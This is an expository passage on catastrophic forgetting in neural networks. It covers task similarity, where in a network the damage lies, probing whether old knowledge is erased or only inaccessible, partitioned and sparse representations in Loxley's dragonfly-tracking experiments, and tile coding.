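The hump had appeared in deep networks before the theory explained it. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found that similarity between tasks could either reduce or increase forgetting on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network that had learned to tell two objects apart, such as a ship and a truck, forgot less if its next task was another pair of objects than if it was a pair of animals. But when the first task included both animals and objects, training on a new pair of objects hurt the old object classes more than the animal classes.

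They explained this by how the network represents the images. A network trained only on objects has not learned to represent animals differently, so it represents every new task fairly similarly to the first, and the slightly less similar task causes more forgetting. A network trained on both has learned to separate them, so learning more about one has little effect on the other. Two further experiments supported this. When Ramasesh and colleagues added a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task, which pushed the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, it forgot less. When they blended the second task's images and labels with the first's in varying proportions, intermediate blends caused the most forgetting. Forgetting therefore depends on how similar the network's representations of the tasks are, which training can change.

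Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, traced the hump to individual hidden units. They generated each task from a "teacher", a fixed network with one hidden unit, and trained a "student" with two hidden units and separate output weights for each task. The student had exactly enough units to learn both tasks perfectly. After the first task, one of its units matched the first teacher and the other was almost idle. What happened next depended on the second teacher:

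- If it was unrelated to the first, the student put the idle unit to work and left the other nearly unchanged.
- If it was the same as the first, the student went on using the trained unit, which did no harm.
- If it was somewhat similar, the student did some of both. The trained unit already gave part of the new answer, so gradient descent turned it towards the second teacher and recruited the idle unit for the rest, which ruined the unit that the first task depended on.

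The title refers to Abraham Maslow's remark that someone whose only tool is a hammer is tempted to treat everything as a nail. Lee and colleagues also found signs of this in two-layer networks trained on photographs of clothing. The networks relied mostly on one or two hidden units for the first task, and they reused those units more when the second task was more similar to the first.

Interleaving old examples with new ones did not remove the difficulty. For tasks of intermediate similarity, a student that started interleaved training from its first-task solution did worse than one first reset to random weights. A strong penalty on changing the weights important to the first task worked better on these tasks, because it kept the trained unit in place and forced the student to use the idle one. However, the penalty also held back learning when the tasks were identical and reusing the trained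 unit would have done no harm. Even with a spare unit, a network does not reliably separate tasks by itself.

This pattern does not appear in every study. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* supports it, finding that tasks with shared but misaligned features interfere more than tasks with separate features, especially in deeper networks. But in *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), forgetting rose steadily as a later task shared fewer classes with the first, even among the least similar tasks. One possible reason is that photographs of different classes still share edges and textures, so these experiments may not have included tasks dissimilar enough for forgetting to fall.

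The evidence from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, is weaker still. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Graham, 2023) is a master's thesis that became public in August 2026. Graham trained agents to cross a network of paths in as few steps as possible. Each agent practised on one layout for 2,500 episodes and on an altered layout for another 2,500, then returned to the original. Across 100 trials at each of three network sizes, Graham found no statistically significant effect of similarity alone. On the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was high for the most similar layouts, fell to about half, and rose again for very different ones, roughly the reverse of the hump. The largest size showed no visible trend.

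This is probably weak evidence about neural networks. Graham's agents stored the value of each action in a lookup table, so they had no hidden units to re-use. Forgetting was measured as the absolute change in the number of steps, which counts an improvement as forgetting. The results varied widely, with changes of up to about 7,000 steps, and few layouts fell at the extremes of similarity. The agents did forget, because training on either layout updated the same cells of the table, and a lookup table keeps tasks apart only if they use different cells.

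### Where the damage lies

To find where in a deep network forgetting occurs, Ramasesh and colleagues trained three common designs of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. They compared each layer's representations of the same images before and after the second task. The layers near the input hardly changed, while those near the output changed a great deal.

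Two interventions suggested that forgetting comes mainly from changes to the highest layers. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task barely lowered accuracy on that task, so the network had little need to change them. When Ramasesh and colleagues restored the highest layers to their values from before the second task, accuracy on the first task rose sharply, whereas restoring the lowest layers helped much less. Training the new task's output layer alone for up to five epochs before training the rest of the network also reduced forgetting, with almost no loss of performance on the new task. Apparently, a freshly initialised output layer disrupts the layers beneath it early in training.

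To measure how much of the first task remained in the network after forgetting, they fed it first-task images and trained a linear classifier on its internal activations. ResNet's accuracy on the first task had fallen from 77.1% to 59.2%, but the linear classifier reached 75.9%. For VGG, the figures were 79.7%, 58.8% and 79.0%, and for DenseNet they were 86.9%, 47.5% and 80.2%. The same classifier reached only 42% to 54% on the activations of untrained networks, so the recovered accuracy did not come merely from the number of activations. After forgetting, the classifier gave more weight to the earlier layers than it had before.

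### Erased or inaccessible?

These results suggest that some "lost" knowledge is still present but the network's output no longer uses it. Savings in relearning had hinted at this in the 1980s. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, tested the idea on a longer sequence. They divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks of ten classes and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on one task after another. The network has four main blocks of layers followed by a final classifier. They used no rehearsal or other protection against forgetting.

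After training on the first task, the network classified 54.8% of that task's test images correctly. After the tenth task, it classified none of them correctly, while its accuracy on the tenth task was 75.1%. Random guessing among the first task's ten classes would have scored 10%, so the score of zero suggests that the network was choosing among all 100 classes and always picked one it had learned later.

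Trivedi and Melwani then froze the network and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the output of each block to sort first-task images into their ten classes. They did this for both the final network and a copy saved just after the first task.

| Where the probe reads | Accuracy after task 1 | Accuracy after task 10 | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (nearest the input) | 64.5% | 66.7% | 103% |
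| Block 2 | 64.0% | 66.3% | 104% |
| Block 3 | 60.5% | 60.3% | 100% |
| Block 4 | 61.6% | 46.8% | 76% |

By this test, training on nine further tasks did no measurable harm to the first three blocks, and the loss was concentrated in the fourth block and the final classifier. Trivedi and Melwani call the difference between the last probe's 46.8% and the network's own 0% the accessibility gap. To test recovery more directly, they froze all four blocks, replaced the final classifier and trained the new one on first-task images. Accuracy returned to 41.5%, about three-quarters of the original 54.8%. They conclude that catastrophic forgetting occurs mainly because the readout can no longer access what the network learned, not because that knowledge is destroyed.

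The old classifier failed partly because the fourth block's representation had rotated. The mean principal angle between the main directions of the old and new representations was 79 degrees, so weights fitted to the old directions responded only weakly to the new representation. The classes were still fairly easy to separate, but along different directions. Trivedi and Melwani also tried to restore the first task by moving the weights in the direction they had moved during its original training, but this failed in every configuration they tested.

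The study's conclusion is broader than its evidence supports. Part of the evidence is that copies of the network saved after each task still work, but a saved copy would keep its accuracy whatever happened to the live network. The remaining tests all train a new linear classifier on labelled images from the old task. They show that the network's features are good enough to relearn the task this way, but not that the network remembers it, since features learned from the 90 later classes might serve nearly as well. A comparison with a network trained only on tasks 2 to 10 would settle the matter, but the study does not include one.

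The size of the recovery is uncertain too. The paper gives the network's original first-task accuracy as both 54.8% and 63.0%, and the new classifier recovers about two-thirds of the higher figure. The probe on the fourth block and the replacement classifier are nearly the same procedure, yet they reached 46.8% and 41.5%, so the results probably depend on how the readout is trained. Trivedi and Melwani also report that probes on the early blocks reach up to 122% of the original accuracy. Most of that surplus existed before any forgetting, because the probe on the first block already beat the full network right after task 1. They give layer-by-layer results only for the first task, but *The Stable Recovery Manifold* (2026), which builds on their study, reports the same division between stable early layers and vulnerable late ones across all ten tasks.

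Other recent work also finds that part of the loss is real. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a linear realignment of the network's features restored most of its performance on an old task. The remaining gap implied some genuine degradation, and for some training methods the realignment recovered slightly less as more tasks followed. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) discusses "spurious forgetting", which brief training on a few old examples can undo. Accuracy measured at a single moment cannot distinguish it from real erasure.

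A stricter probe avoids relearning the old material. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trains its probes only on text built from rules that later training kept, and tests them on text that uses rules that later training dropped. They succeed only if the network still represents the dropped rules in the same way as the kept ones. The paper distinguishes fast suppression of the old behaviour from slower drift in the underlying representations. If that holds generally, how much a network can recover depends on how long the new training lasts.

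### Which layers need partitions

Inaccessible knowledge is as useless to a network's user as erased knowledge until someone repairs the readout, and every repair described above needed old examples. The location of the damage still matters for prevention, because it suggests that tasks can share the early layers and need separate partitions only near the output. Ramasesh and colleagues tested this by giving each task its own copy of the network's deepest stages. Two task-specific stages were enough to recover a significant part of the lost accuracy in all three designs. The method requires knowing which task an image belongs to, and they offered it as evidence about where forgetting happens, not as a remedy.

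Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *Layers Matter*, seem to recommend the opposite. For methods that penalise changes to important weights, they recommend protecting the early layers strongly and letting the deeper ones change, because layers differ greatly in how sharply a small change raises the old task's loss. The early layers may therefore change little in ordinary training but still do the most damage to the old task if they are changed. The two findings are compatible if the deep layers have partitions. A network could then keep its early layers nearly fixed for all tasks and let each task freely change its own part of the deep layers.

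This division probably depends on the tasks. Photographs of different things share edges and textures, which early layers detect. Tasks with scrambled pixels lack these common features at the input, so sharing the first layers would be harder to justify.

The deep weights can also change without causing forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues rotated the second task's features in a simplified model until they had no overlap with the first task's. The final layer's weights then changed substantially during the second task, but the model's predictions on the first task did not change.

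## How does dividing a representation into partitions stop the overwriting?

In the earlier three-feature example, learning $b$ spoiled the answer for $a$ because both inputs used the middle feature. A partitioned representation prevents this by giving each task its own block of positions in a longer list of features and setting every other position to zero. With two tasks and three features, the list has six positions. Inputs from task A fill the first three, and inputs from task B fill the last three:

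$$\varphi(a) = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), \qquad \varphi(b) = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1)$$

Every term of the dot product $\varphi(a)\cdot\varphi(b)$ now contains a zero, so the overlap is 0 instead of 1. By the interference formula, a step on $b$ therefore changes the output for $a$ by exactly zero. Training from zero weights, first on $a$ and then on $b$, gives this result:

| Stage | Weights | Output for $a$ (target 1) | Output for $b$ (target −1) |
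|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After learning $a$ | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| After learning $b$ | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, −0.5, −0.5) | 1 | −1 |

With shared features, the output for $a$ fell to 0.25 after the network learned $b$, and was still only 0.8125 after a second round of training on both. One round is enough with separate blocks. The size and number of training steps on task B don't affect the output for $a$, because the features of task A are zero for every input from task B.

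Partitions also let a model learn tasks that contradict each other. Suppose both tasks use the input $(1, 1, 0)$, but the right answer is 1 in task A and −1 in task B. No set of three weights can produce both answers. With six weights, the input becomes $(1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ in task A and $(0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0)$ in task B, and each answer has its own weights. The position of the block identifies the task, so the user has to know which task an input belongs to before encoding it.

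### What separation costs

With partitions, the example needs six weights instead of three, and $T$ tasks would need $3T$. The network also loses any head start from shared features, because the output for $b$ stays at 0 until training on $b$ begins, instead of moving to 0.5 while the network learns $a$. Staying at 0 helps when the target is −1, because the starting error is 1 instead of 1.5, but the network can no longer benefit when the tasks agree. Störk objects to strict isolation because nothing learned in one compartment can help another.

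A designer can avoid adding weights by dividing the existing list of features into pieces instead of copying the whole list for each task. Suppose task A keeps only the first of the original three features and task B only the third. Training on $a$ then sets the first weight to 1, and training on $b$ sets the third to −1. The weights end at $(1, 0, -1)$, the joint solution that sequential training did not reach when both tasks used all three features. One weight per task is enough here because each task has only one answer to store. In general, dividing the features works as long as each piece has enough memory capacity for its task, and the number of tasks that fit depends on how small the pieces can be.

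### Where the protection can fail

The zeros protect old weights only from gradient updates. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* identifies tasks with completely separate features as the best case for avoiding forgetting, but warns that weight decay can still fade the unused features. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step to discourage large values. If it shrinks them by 0.01% per step, then after 10,000 steps on task B the weights for $a$ and the output both fall to 37% of their old values. The trainer can avoid this by applying the decay only to the current partition.

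A weight that all partitions share also brings back the overlap. Many models add a constant term to their output, which acts as a seventh feature that is always 1. The overlap between $a$ and $b$ is then 1 again, and learning $b$ lowers the output for $a$ from 1 to about 0.56.

Deep networks are more vulnerable to overwriting because training also changes their features. By the layer-by-layer formula, partitioning a hidden layer protects the weights leading directly into and out of it. All tasks still share the earlier layers, so training on a new task can change the input those layers send to an old partition.

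Experiments match the theory when the separation is complete. Störk simulated a linear model on fixed features and found that it could learn a second task with separate features while the error on the first stayed below $10^{-17}$. When the features overlapped and the tasks conflicted, ordinary training raised the error on the first task by 13.94. Blocking every update that would harm the first task kept it intact but left the same error of 13.94 on the second, so protecting old weights in a shared representation only moved the error from one task to the other.

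*Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) reports a similar result for a memory model that stored 40 items one after another. When different items had separate, frozen parts of the model, retention of the first item stayed at about 0.82. In a shared model, it fell from 0.82 to 0.48, and penalizing changes to old weights did not slow the decline. Storing a later item produced a gradient of exactly zero on the first item's weights in the separated model and 0.28 in the shared one.

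### Tracking a dragonfly

Loxley tested partitions on a planning problem in which a program has to follow a dragonfly through a short sequence of video frames. The program places a square window on each frame, and between frames it can shift the window by one window-width left, right, up or down, or leave it in place. It is given the dragonfly's position in every frame, so it doesn't have to detect anything. Its goal is to minimize the squared distance between the window and the dragonfly, added up over all the frames.

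A greedy tracker, which always makes the move that brings it closest to the target in the next frame, can fall behind and never catch up. In Loxley's one-dimensional example, the target is at positions 0, 0, 2 and 3 in four successive frames, and the tracker starts at 0 and can stay or move forward by one between frames. A greedy tracker stays at 0 in the second frame and is then one step behind in the last two, for a total error of 2. A tracker that moves forward in the second frame is one step ahead in that frame and on target afterwards, for a total error of 1.

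Dynamic programming finds the best plan by working backwards from the last frame. It computes the cost-to-go $J_k(x)$, which is the lowest total cost still to come when the window is at location $x$ in frame $k$. If $d_k$ is the dragonfly's position and $u$ is one of the five possible moves, then

$$J_k(x) = \min_u \left[\,|x - d_k|^2 + J_{k+1}(x + u)\,\right]$$

Exact dynamic programming stores one value for every location in every frame, in a table that can become far too large in bigger problems. Neuro-dynamic programming replaces the table with a function approximator. Loxley used a weighted sum of features, $r_k\cdot v_k(x)$, where $v_k(x)$ lists the features of the image inside the window and $r_k$ holds the weights for frame $k$.

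Training also runs backwards through the frames. For each location $x$, the program uses the weights for the next frame to compute a target $\beta$, the lowest cost that any of the five moves seems to offer. It then takes a gradient step:

$$r_k \leftarrow r_k + \eta\,\big(\beta - r_k\cdot v_k(x)\big)\,v_k(x)$$

This is the earlier gradient rule for a weighted sum, with $v_k(x)$ as the representation and $\beta$ as the correct answer. The program cycles through all the locations until the weights settle. When a new tracking task begins, training continues from the weights of the last task. The interference formula therefore applies exactly, and a new task damages an old one to the extent that the image features of their windows overlap.

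### Three ways to encode the window

The simplest representation is the raw image. A window of 110 by 110 pixels gives 12,100 brightness values, none of them negative. The dot product of any two windows is therefore positive unless one is black wherever the other is not, so almost every pair of windows overlaps.

The second representation is a sparse code. It rebuilds the image as a sum of Gabor functions, which are small patches of stripes that fade out towards their edges. Each function has a coefficient that sets how much of it goes into the sum, and the list of coefficients is the representation. Loxley found the coefficients by least squares, which makes the difference between the sum and the real image as small as possible. The sizes and shapes of the patches came from an earlier model in *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics* (Loxley, 2013), which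 fitted the size, proportions and stripe width of Gabor functions to photographs. A code is called complete when it has as many coefficients as the image has pixels.

The third representation is an over-complete sparse code, which has more coefficients than pixels. Loxley used 2.25 coefficients per pixel, or 27,225 for a full window.

*AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) places sparse codes between local codes, in which each item has its own unit, and dense codes, in which most units are active for every item. A sparse code keeps some overlap between items, which allows some generalisation, but it causes less interference than a dense code. Loxley's codes were only mildly sparse by this standard. About 20% of the coefficients lay within 0.1 of zero, compared with 0.05% of the pixel values.

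### Four tasks in sequence

In each run, Loxley picked four of eight tracking tasks at random and trained the network on them one after another until the weights converged. Loxley then divided the total cost of the network's plan by the cost of the greedy plan, and averaged this ratio over 200 random selections. A ratio below 1 means the network did better than the greedy tracker, and exact dynamic programming gives the lowest possible ratio.

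Without partitions, the network tracked optimally only on the fourth and most recent task, and the earlier it had learned a task, the worse it performed. With raw pixels, it did worse than the greedy tracker on all three earlier tasks. With the complete sparse code, it still forgot, but substantially less. A fourth code, whose features were uncorrelated but not sparse, did about as well, so the advantage over pixels probably came more from removing correlations than from sparsity. The 200 selections all came from the same eight tasks, so the average is less general than one might expect from 200 selections.

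The benefit of a sparse code without partitions is easier to see in the fly's sense of smell, where the code is much sparser. Baldi and Vershynin (2021), in *A theory of capacity and sparse neural encoding*, cite measurements in which an odour activated 59% of the neurons at an early stage, but only 6% of about 2,500 cells at the next. If odours activated cells at random, two odours would share, on average, 59% of their active neurons at the first stage and 6% at the second. *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies* (2021) reports that a learning algorithm based on this circuit forgets less than alternatives such as the classic perceptron rule. Some overlap remains, however, and its effects can add up over thousands of training steps.

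Loxley then divided each representation into equal partitions and trained each task on its own partition, with all other features set to zero. With four partitions, the network tracked optimally on all four tasks for every code, including raw pixels. Training was otherwise unchanged and never returned to an earlier task.

### How many partitions fit

Dividing 12,100 pixels into four partitions makes each one large, with 3,025 weights. The number of tasks the network can hold depends on how small a partition can be and still have room for its task. Loxley estimated this minimum size from the number of costs each partition has to store, which is about 30 per frame because a tracking task has at most about 30 possible window locations in any one frame.

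Loxley measured how many features of each kind (the columns of the feature table) it took to reach a rank, and so a memory capacity, of 30. The complete sparse code needed 30, the theoretical minimum, while raw pixels needed about 1,200. Dividing the total number of features by the number each task needs gives the number of partitions:

- Raw pixels: $12{,}100 / 1{,}200 \approx 10$
- Complete sparse code: $12{,}100 / 30 \approx 403$
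- Over-complete sparse code: $27{,}225 / 30 \approx 907$

Störk found that this way of counting works in simulation. When each new task was confined to unused directions, the error stayed at zero until the tasks had used up all the directions, and then began to rise.

### Why pixels need so many weights

Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same brightness, so in practice the weights on two of them can store only one answer. Suppose a network must output 1 when two neighbouring pixels have values of 0.50 and 0.51, and 0 when they have values of 0.80 and 0.81. The two weights would have to be −270 and about 267. Gradient descent would take an enormous number of steps to reach them, and a change of 0.01 in one pixel would then shift the output by about 2.7.

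Loxley's measure of capacity takes this into account. The singular values of the feature table measure how strongly the features vary in each independent direction, and Loxley counted only those of at least 0.1. The two-pixel table has singular values of about 1.3 and 0.002, so its capacity by this count is one. Loxley notes that the 40-fold difference between pixels and the sparse code is sensitive to the cut-off. Rescaling the features would also change the count.

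Gabor coefficients avoid most of this waste. In Loxley's data, neighbouring coefficients were uncorrelated and took positive and negative values about equally often, so their products nearly cancelled when summed over many windows. The columns of the feature table were therefore almost perpendicular, and each added a direction strong enough to use. Any other method of removing correlations would have the same effect. A complete code rearranges the information already in the pixels so that the weights can use all of it.

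Decorrelation also speeds up learning. Averaged over six tracking tasks, the error shrank by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every 4,000 iterations with raw pixels, every 132 with the complete sparse code and every 36 with the over-complete one. Each iteration on the over-complete code takes longer because its vectors are 2.25 times as long, so its advantage over the complete code is smaller in computing time than in iterations.

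Correlation has a similar effect in models of biological memory. According to *Computational principles of biological memory* (2015), sparser patterns let a memory store more items with less information in each, but correlations severely limit this gain unless the patterns are very sparse.

### Why the experiments fell short of the count

Loxley tested the prediction by repeatedly doubling the number of partitions, from 8 to 512, while still training on four tasks, which filled only four partitions.

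| | Raw pixels | Complete sparse code | Over-complete sparse code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted maximum number of partitions | 10 | 403 | 907 |
| Most partitions with optimal tracking | 8 | 128 | 256 |
| Next number tested, no longer optimal | 16 | 256 | 512 |
| Weights per partition at the last success | about 1,510 | about 95 | about 106 |
| Weights per partition at the first failure | about 760 | about 47 | about 53 |

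For raw pixels, the results are consistent with the predicted 10 partitions, since 8 worked and 16 did not. The two sparse codes did worse than predicted. Partitions of about 50 weights failed, although 30 should have been enough. Both codes needed between about 1.5 and 3.5 times as many weights as the count predicts.

Loxley's explanation is that a sensible learning rate becomes difficult to find as a partition approaches its capacity. In gradient descent, the feature direction with the most variation limits the learning rate, because a larger step would overshoot and increase the error. The direction with the least variation learns slowest, and the ratio of variation between the two directions determines how long training takes. If the features were independent random numbers, a standard estimate for 30 locations puts this ratio at about 13 with 95 weights and about 80 with 47. With exactly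 30 weights, it would typically be in the thousands. The solution exists, but gradient descent may not reach it in a reasonable time. The remaining errors probably also compound, since the targets for each frame come from the approximate costs for the next.

*LoRanPAC* (Peng, Agterberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem on a larger scale. The method expanded the output of a pre-trained image network to 100,000 random features and fitted a single linear classifier to a long sequence of tasks. The classifier could in principle fit every example perfectly. But as tasks accumulated, the strength of the weakest feature directions dropped to around $10^{-5}$, against $10^{11}$ for the strongest, and the training error then exploded and accuracy collapsed. Discarding the weakest 5% of directions restored stable performance. The method did not use gradient descent, so a better learning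 rate would not have helped. A system that uses its full theoretical capacity is generally fragile, so a designer should leave part of each partition unused.

Loxley filled only four of the 128 partitions, but those four tasks, in partitions of 95 weights, should behave the same if the other 124 are full. In a linear network with fixed features, training on one partition has no effect on the others. The test therefore shows how small a partition can be. It is weaker evidence about variety, because 128 real tasks might include some with more locations or more difficult costs than these eight tasks.

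### What over-completeness adds

The sparse codes needed similar numbers of weights per task, so the over-complete code's advantage is that it has more weights to divide among tasks. But expanding a representation does not automatically raise its capacity. If each new feature is a fixed weighted sum of the old ones, the table gains columns but its rank cannot rise. For example, 100 pixels recoded this way as 225 numbers still have a capacity of at most 100.

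Loxley measured a capacity of over 200 for windows of 10 by 10 pixels, so the over-complete coefficients cannot have been fixed weighted sums of the pixels. The least-squares problem has infinitely many solutions because there are 225 unknown coefficients and only 100 pixels to match. The solution the solver returned must have depended non-linearly on the image, and the extra capacity comes from this non-linearity.

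McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *RanPAC* with a pre-trained image network. They multiplied its 768 output features by a large matrix of fixed random numbers and applied a non-linear function to the results. Accuracy on a sequence of ten image-classification tasks rose with the number of new features. Without the non-linear function, even a very large expansion did no better than the original features.

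Expansion and decorrelation work best together. In *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues expanded raw pixels into 25,000 fixed random features and removed the correlations between them. They presented the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 one at a time, in a single pass.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| Expansion and decorrelation | 28.6% |
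| Decorrelation only | 19.0% |
| Expansion only | 12.0% |
| Neither | 10.4% |

A network that saw all the classes mixed in a single pass reached 33.0%, and one that learned the classes in sequence without protection reached 1.0%.

These systems avoid overwriting without partitions. Their features are fixed, and instead of taking gradient steps they add each example to running totals, such as the sum of the feature vectors in each class, then compute the classifier from these totals. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the classifier is the same whether the tasks arrive in sequence or mixed together. The drawback is that decorrelating the features requires a total for every pair of them, which for 10,000 features means 100 million numbers. Fixed expansions are still in use, and *Forward-Only Continual Learning* (2025) uses one with 8,192 features.

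Baldi and Vershynin prove that a linear map from $n$ inputs can store $K$ arbitrary input-output pairs only if $K$ is at most $n$, which agrees with Loxley's count. A threshold unit, which outputs only 0 or 1, can store about ten times as many pairs as it has inputs if only about 2% of the required outputs are 1. This gain comes from sparse outputs rather than sparse inputs, so it would not help the dragonfly tracker, whose outputs are costs that can take any value.

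### Generalising within a partition

Loxley's method gives each task its own small function approximator. Unlike a lookup table, the approximator can estimate the cost of a window location it has never stored, because windows with similar features get similar estimates. The number of states can then be much larger than the number of weights or training examples, though Loxley acknowledges that the estimates may be less than optimal in that case.

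The experiments did not test generalisation, since every location served as a training example. High capacity also makes generalisation harder. A partition with 30 weights for 30 locations is no smaller than a table with 30 cells. If its features were also perfectly uncorrelated and equally strong, the representations of any two locations would not overlap, so learning the cost of one would provide no information about the others, as in a lookup table. Generalisation requires overlap between the representations of states within a task, so a partition does not fully achieve both the reported capacity and the promised generalisation at the same time.

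Partitioning a code also limits the information available to each task. When Loxley divides the complete sparse code into 128 partitions, each task gets about 95 of the 12,100 coefficients that describe its window. This is enough to tell 30 locations apart, but a task that depended on recognising the dragonfly itself would probably need far more of the image.

Loxley fixed the partitions by hand, made them all the same size, and told the network which one to use for each task. Loxley suggests that a formula could compute the partition from the dragonfly's starting position, but did not test this. Equal partitions waste room on easy tasks and may leave too little for hard ones. Loxley also proposes putting tasks that generalise well to each other on the same partition, which would restore some of the transfer lost by separating them. A designer would have to judge in advance which tasks these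 are, and a wrong guess would bring back overwriting within the shared partition.

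## How can the input space be divided so that nearby inputs still share what is learned?

Loxley's partitions separate whole tasks, so someone has to know where one task ends and the next begins. Dividing the input space instead removes the need for task labels, because an input's position determines which weights it uses. Nearby inputs share weights and benefit from each other's training, while distant inputs use different weights and cannot interfere with each other.

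A lookup table is the crudest way to divide the input space. Suppose an input has two coordinates between 0 and 1, such as the position and speed of a cart. A table that cuts each coordinate into four equal ranges has 16 cells, with one weight each. It represents an input as a list of 16 features, with a 1 for the cell that contains the input and a 0 everywhere else. Two inputs in the same cell have identical representations, so the table must give them the same answer. The representations of inputs in different cells do not overlap, even if the inputs lie just either side of a boundary. Larger cells share what is learned among more inputs, but the table must then give all those inputs the same answer. The table can distinguish more inputs if the cells are smaller, but the system has to train on each cell separately.

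### Overlapping grids

Laying several coarse grids over the same space, each shifted slightly from the others, reduces this trade-off. In *A New Approach to Manipulator Control*, Albus (1975) used this idea in a robot-arm controller based on a theory of how the cerebellum coordinates movement. Researchers now call the method tile coding and the cells tiles.

*Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks* (Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues, 2020) illustrates tile coding with three 4-by-4 grids, whose 48 tiles give 48 features. Every input lies in one tile of each grid, so exactly three features are 1. If a second input shares two of the first input's tiles, the overlap between them is 2, while the overlap of the first input with itself is 3. By the interference formula, a gradient step on the first input then changes the second output by two-thirds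 as much as the first. If the step raises the first output by 0.6, the second rises by 0.4. The output rises by 0.2 for an input that shares one tile and does not change for an input that shares none.

If each grid is shifted a third of a tile from the last in both directions, the grid lines cut the square into about 144 regions, each with its own combination of tiles. The code can therefore distinguish as many inputs as a 12-by-12 lookup table, with a third of the weights. But it cannot store 144 unrelated answers. The 16 features of each grid always add up to 1, so at least two of the 48 features are redundant and the memory capacity is at most 46. Tile coding saves weights only when neighbouring inputs need similar answers.

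Albus argued that controlling an arm meets this condition. A joint should do nearly the same thing in nearly the same situation, but the right action in one situation gives no information about the right action in a very different one. He contrasted this with the Perceptron, an early neural network in which almost every pair of inputs activates many of the same units. Fourteen years before McCloskey and Cohen's paper, he called the resulting damage "learning interference" and traced it to the same overlap that produces generalisation. His remedy was interleaved training, repeating the training on both inputs until the weights suited them.

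### How far learning spreads

The width of the tiles determines how far each piece of learning spreads, and the number of grids determines how smoothly the effect fades. Take a single coordinate, tiles of width $w$, and $n$ grids, each shifted by $w/n$. Two inputs a distance $d$ apart share about $n(1 - d/w)$ of their $n$ tiles, so a step on one carries over to the other by a factor of about

$$1 - \frac{d}{w}$$

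This falls to zero when $d$ equals $w$. Adding grids makes the steps between 1 and 0 smaller but doesn't increase the distance over which inputs share cells. In one of Albus's examples, every input activates four cells. Input 1 shares three of its cells with input 2, two with input 3, one with input 4, and none with input 5.

The designer can choose a different tile width for each coordinate, or vary the width along a coordinate. The signal to an elbow motor depends more on the elbow's own position and speed than on the wrist's, so the tiles might be narrow for the elbow readings and wide for the wrist's. The direction in which the grids are shifted also matters. Albus shifted his along one diagonal, so learning spreads further in that direction. In his two-dimensional example, the input (3, 3) shares three of its four cells with (4, 4) but only two with (4, 2).

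Albus also gave the controller its command, such as "reach", "lift" or "slap", as another input coordinate. If two commands are far enough apart on that coordinate, their inputs share no cells, and the arm learns a separate response for each. Partitioning by task is therefore a special case of partitioning the input space, with the task as one of the inputs.

### The exponential growth in tiles

With $k$ tiles per coordinate and $n$ coordinates, one grid has $k^n$ tiles. Four tiles per coordinate give 16 tiles for two coordinates, 256 for four and more than a million for ten. Albus estimated that a realistic arm would have at least ten input variables with about 30 distinguishable values each, which gives $30^{10}$ (about 590 trillion) combinations. More tiles also require more training data, since a tile that no training example has reached holds no useful information.

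Albus's solution was hashing, in which a fixed pseudo-random rule assigns every possible cell to one of a much smaller number of real memory locations. Several cells share each location, so inputs that are far apart can overlap by accident. Albus calculated that with 20 active cells per input and 2,000 locations, two distant inputs share no location 82% of the time, one location about a sixth of the time, and three or more about once in a thousand. With 20,000 locations, they share none 98% of the time.

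He concluded that a memory 100 times larger than the number of active cells works nearly as well as one with a location for every possible cell. This holds for any single pair of inputs, but less well over a long history of training. If the controller later learns 1,000 distant inputs, it makes 20,000 changes to 2,000 weights, an average of ten per weight. The memory also cannot hold more than 2,000 unrelated answers. Hashing therefore suits systems that keep practising and visit only a small part of their input space, as robot arms probably do.

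Another way to avoid the exponential growth is to tile each coordinate separately. Ten coordinates with four tiles each then need 40 tiles per grid instead of about a million. But this brings back much of the overlap. Two random inputs share a tile on any one coordinate about a quarter of the time, so with separate tiles they share about a quarter of their active features, however many coordinates there are. With joint tiles, they must match on every coordinate, so the share falls to 1/16 for two coordinates and 1/256 for four. A weighted sum of separate tiles also cannot represent interactions between coordinates. It can learn that high speed is good and that being near the top of a hill is good, but not that high speed is good only near the top.

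### Memories with local receptive fields

A grid covers every part of the space with tiles, including parts where no input ever falls. Some models of human memory instead scatter units through the space, and each unit responds only to inputs in the region around it, called its receptive field.

Kruschke (1990), in *ALCOVE*, used such units in a model of how people learn categories. Each hidden unit has a position in the input space, and its activation falls off as $e^{-cd}$, where $d$ is its distance from the current input and a larger $c$ makes the field narrower. The activation never reaches zero, so some overlap always remains, but it quickly becomes negligible with distance. *Human Category Learning* (1993) reports that a standard backpropagation network catastrophically forgot earlier associations when it trained on new examples, and that ALCOVE did not. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed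 Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, noted that widening ALCOVE's receptive fields increases the interference, as the formula predicts.

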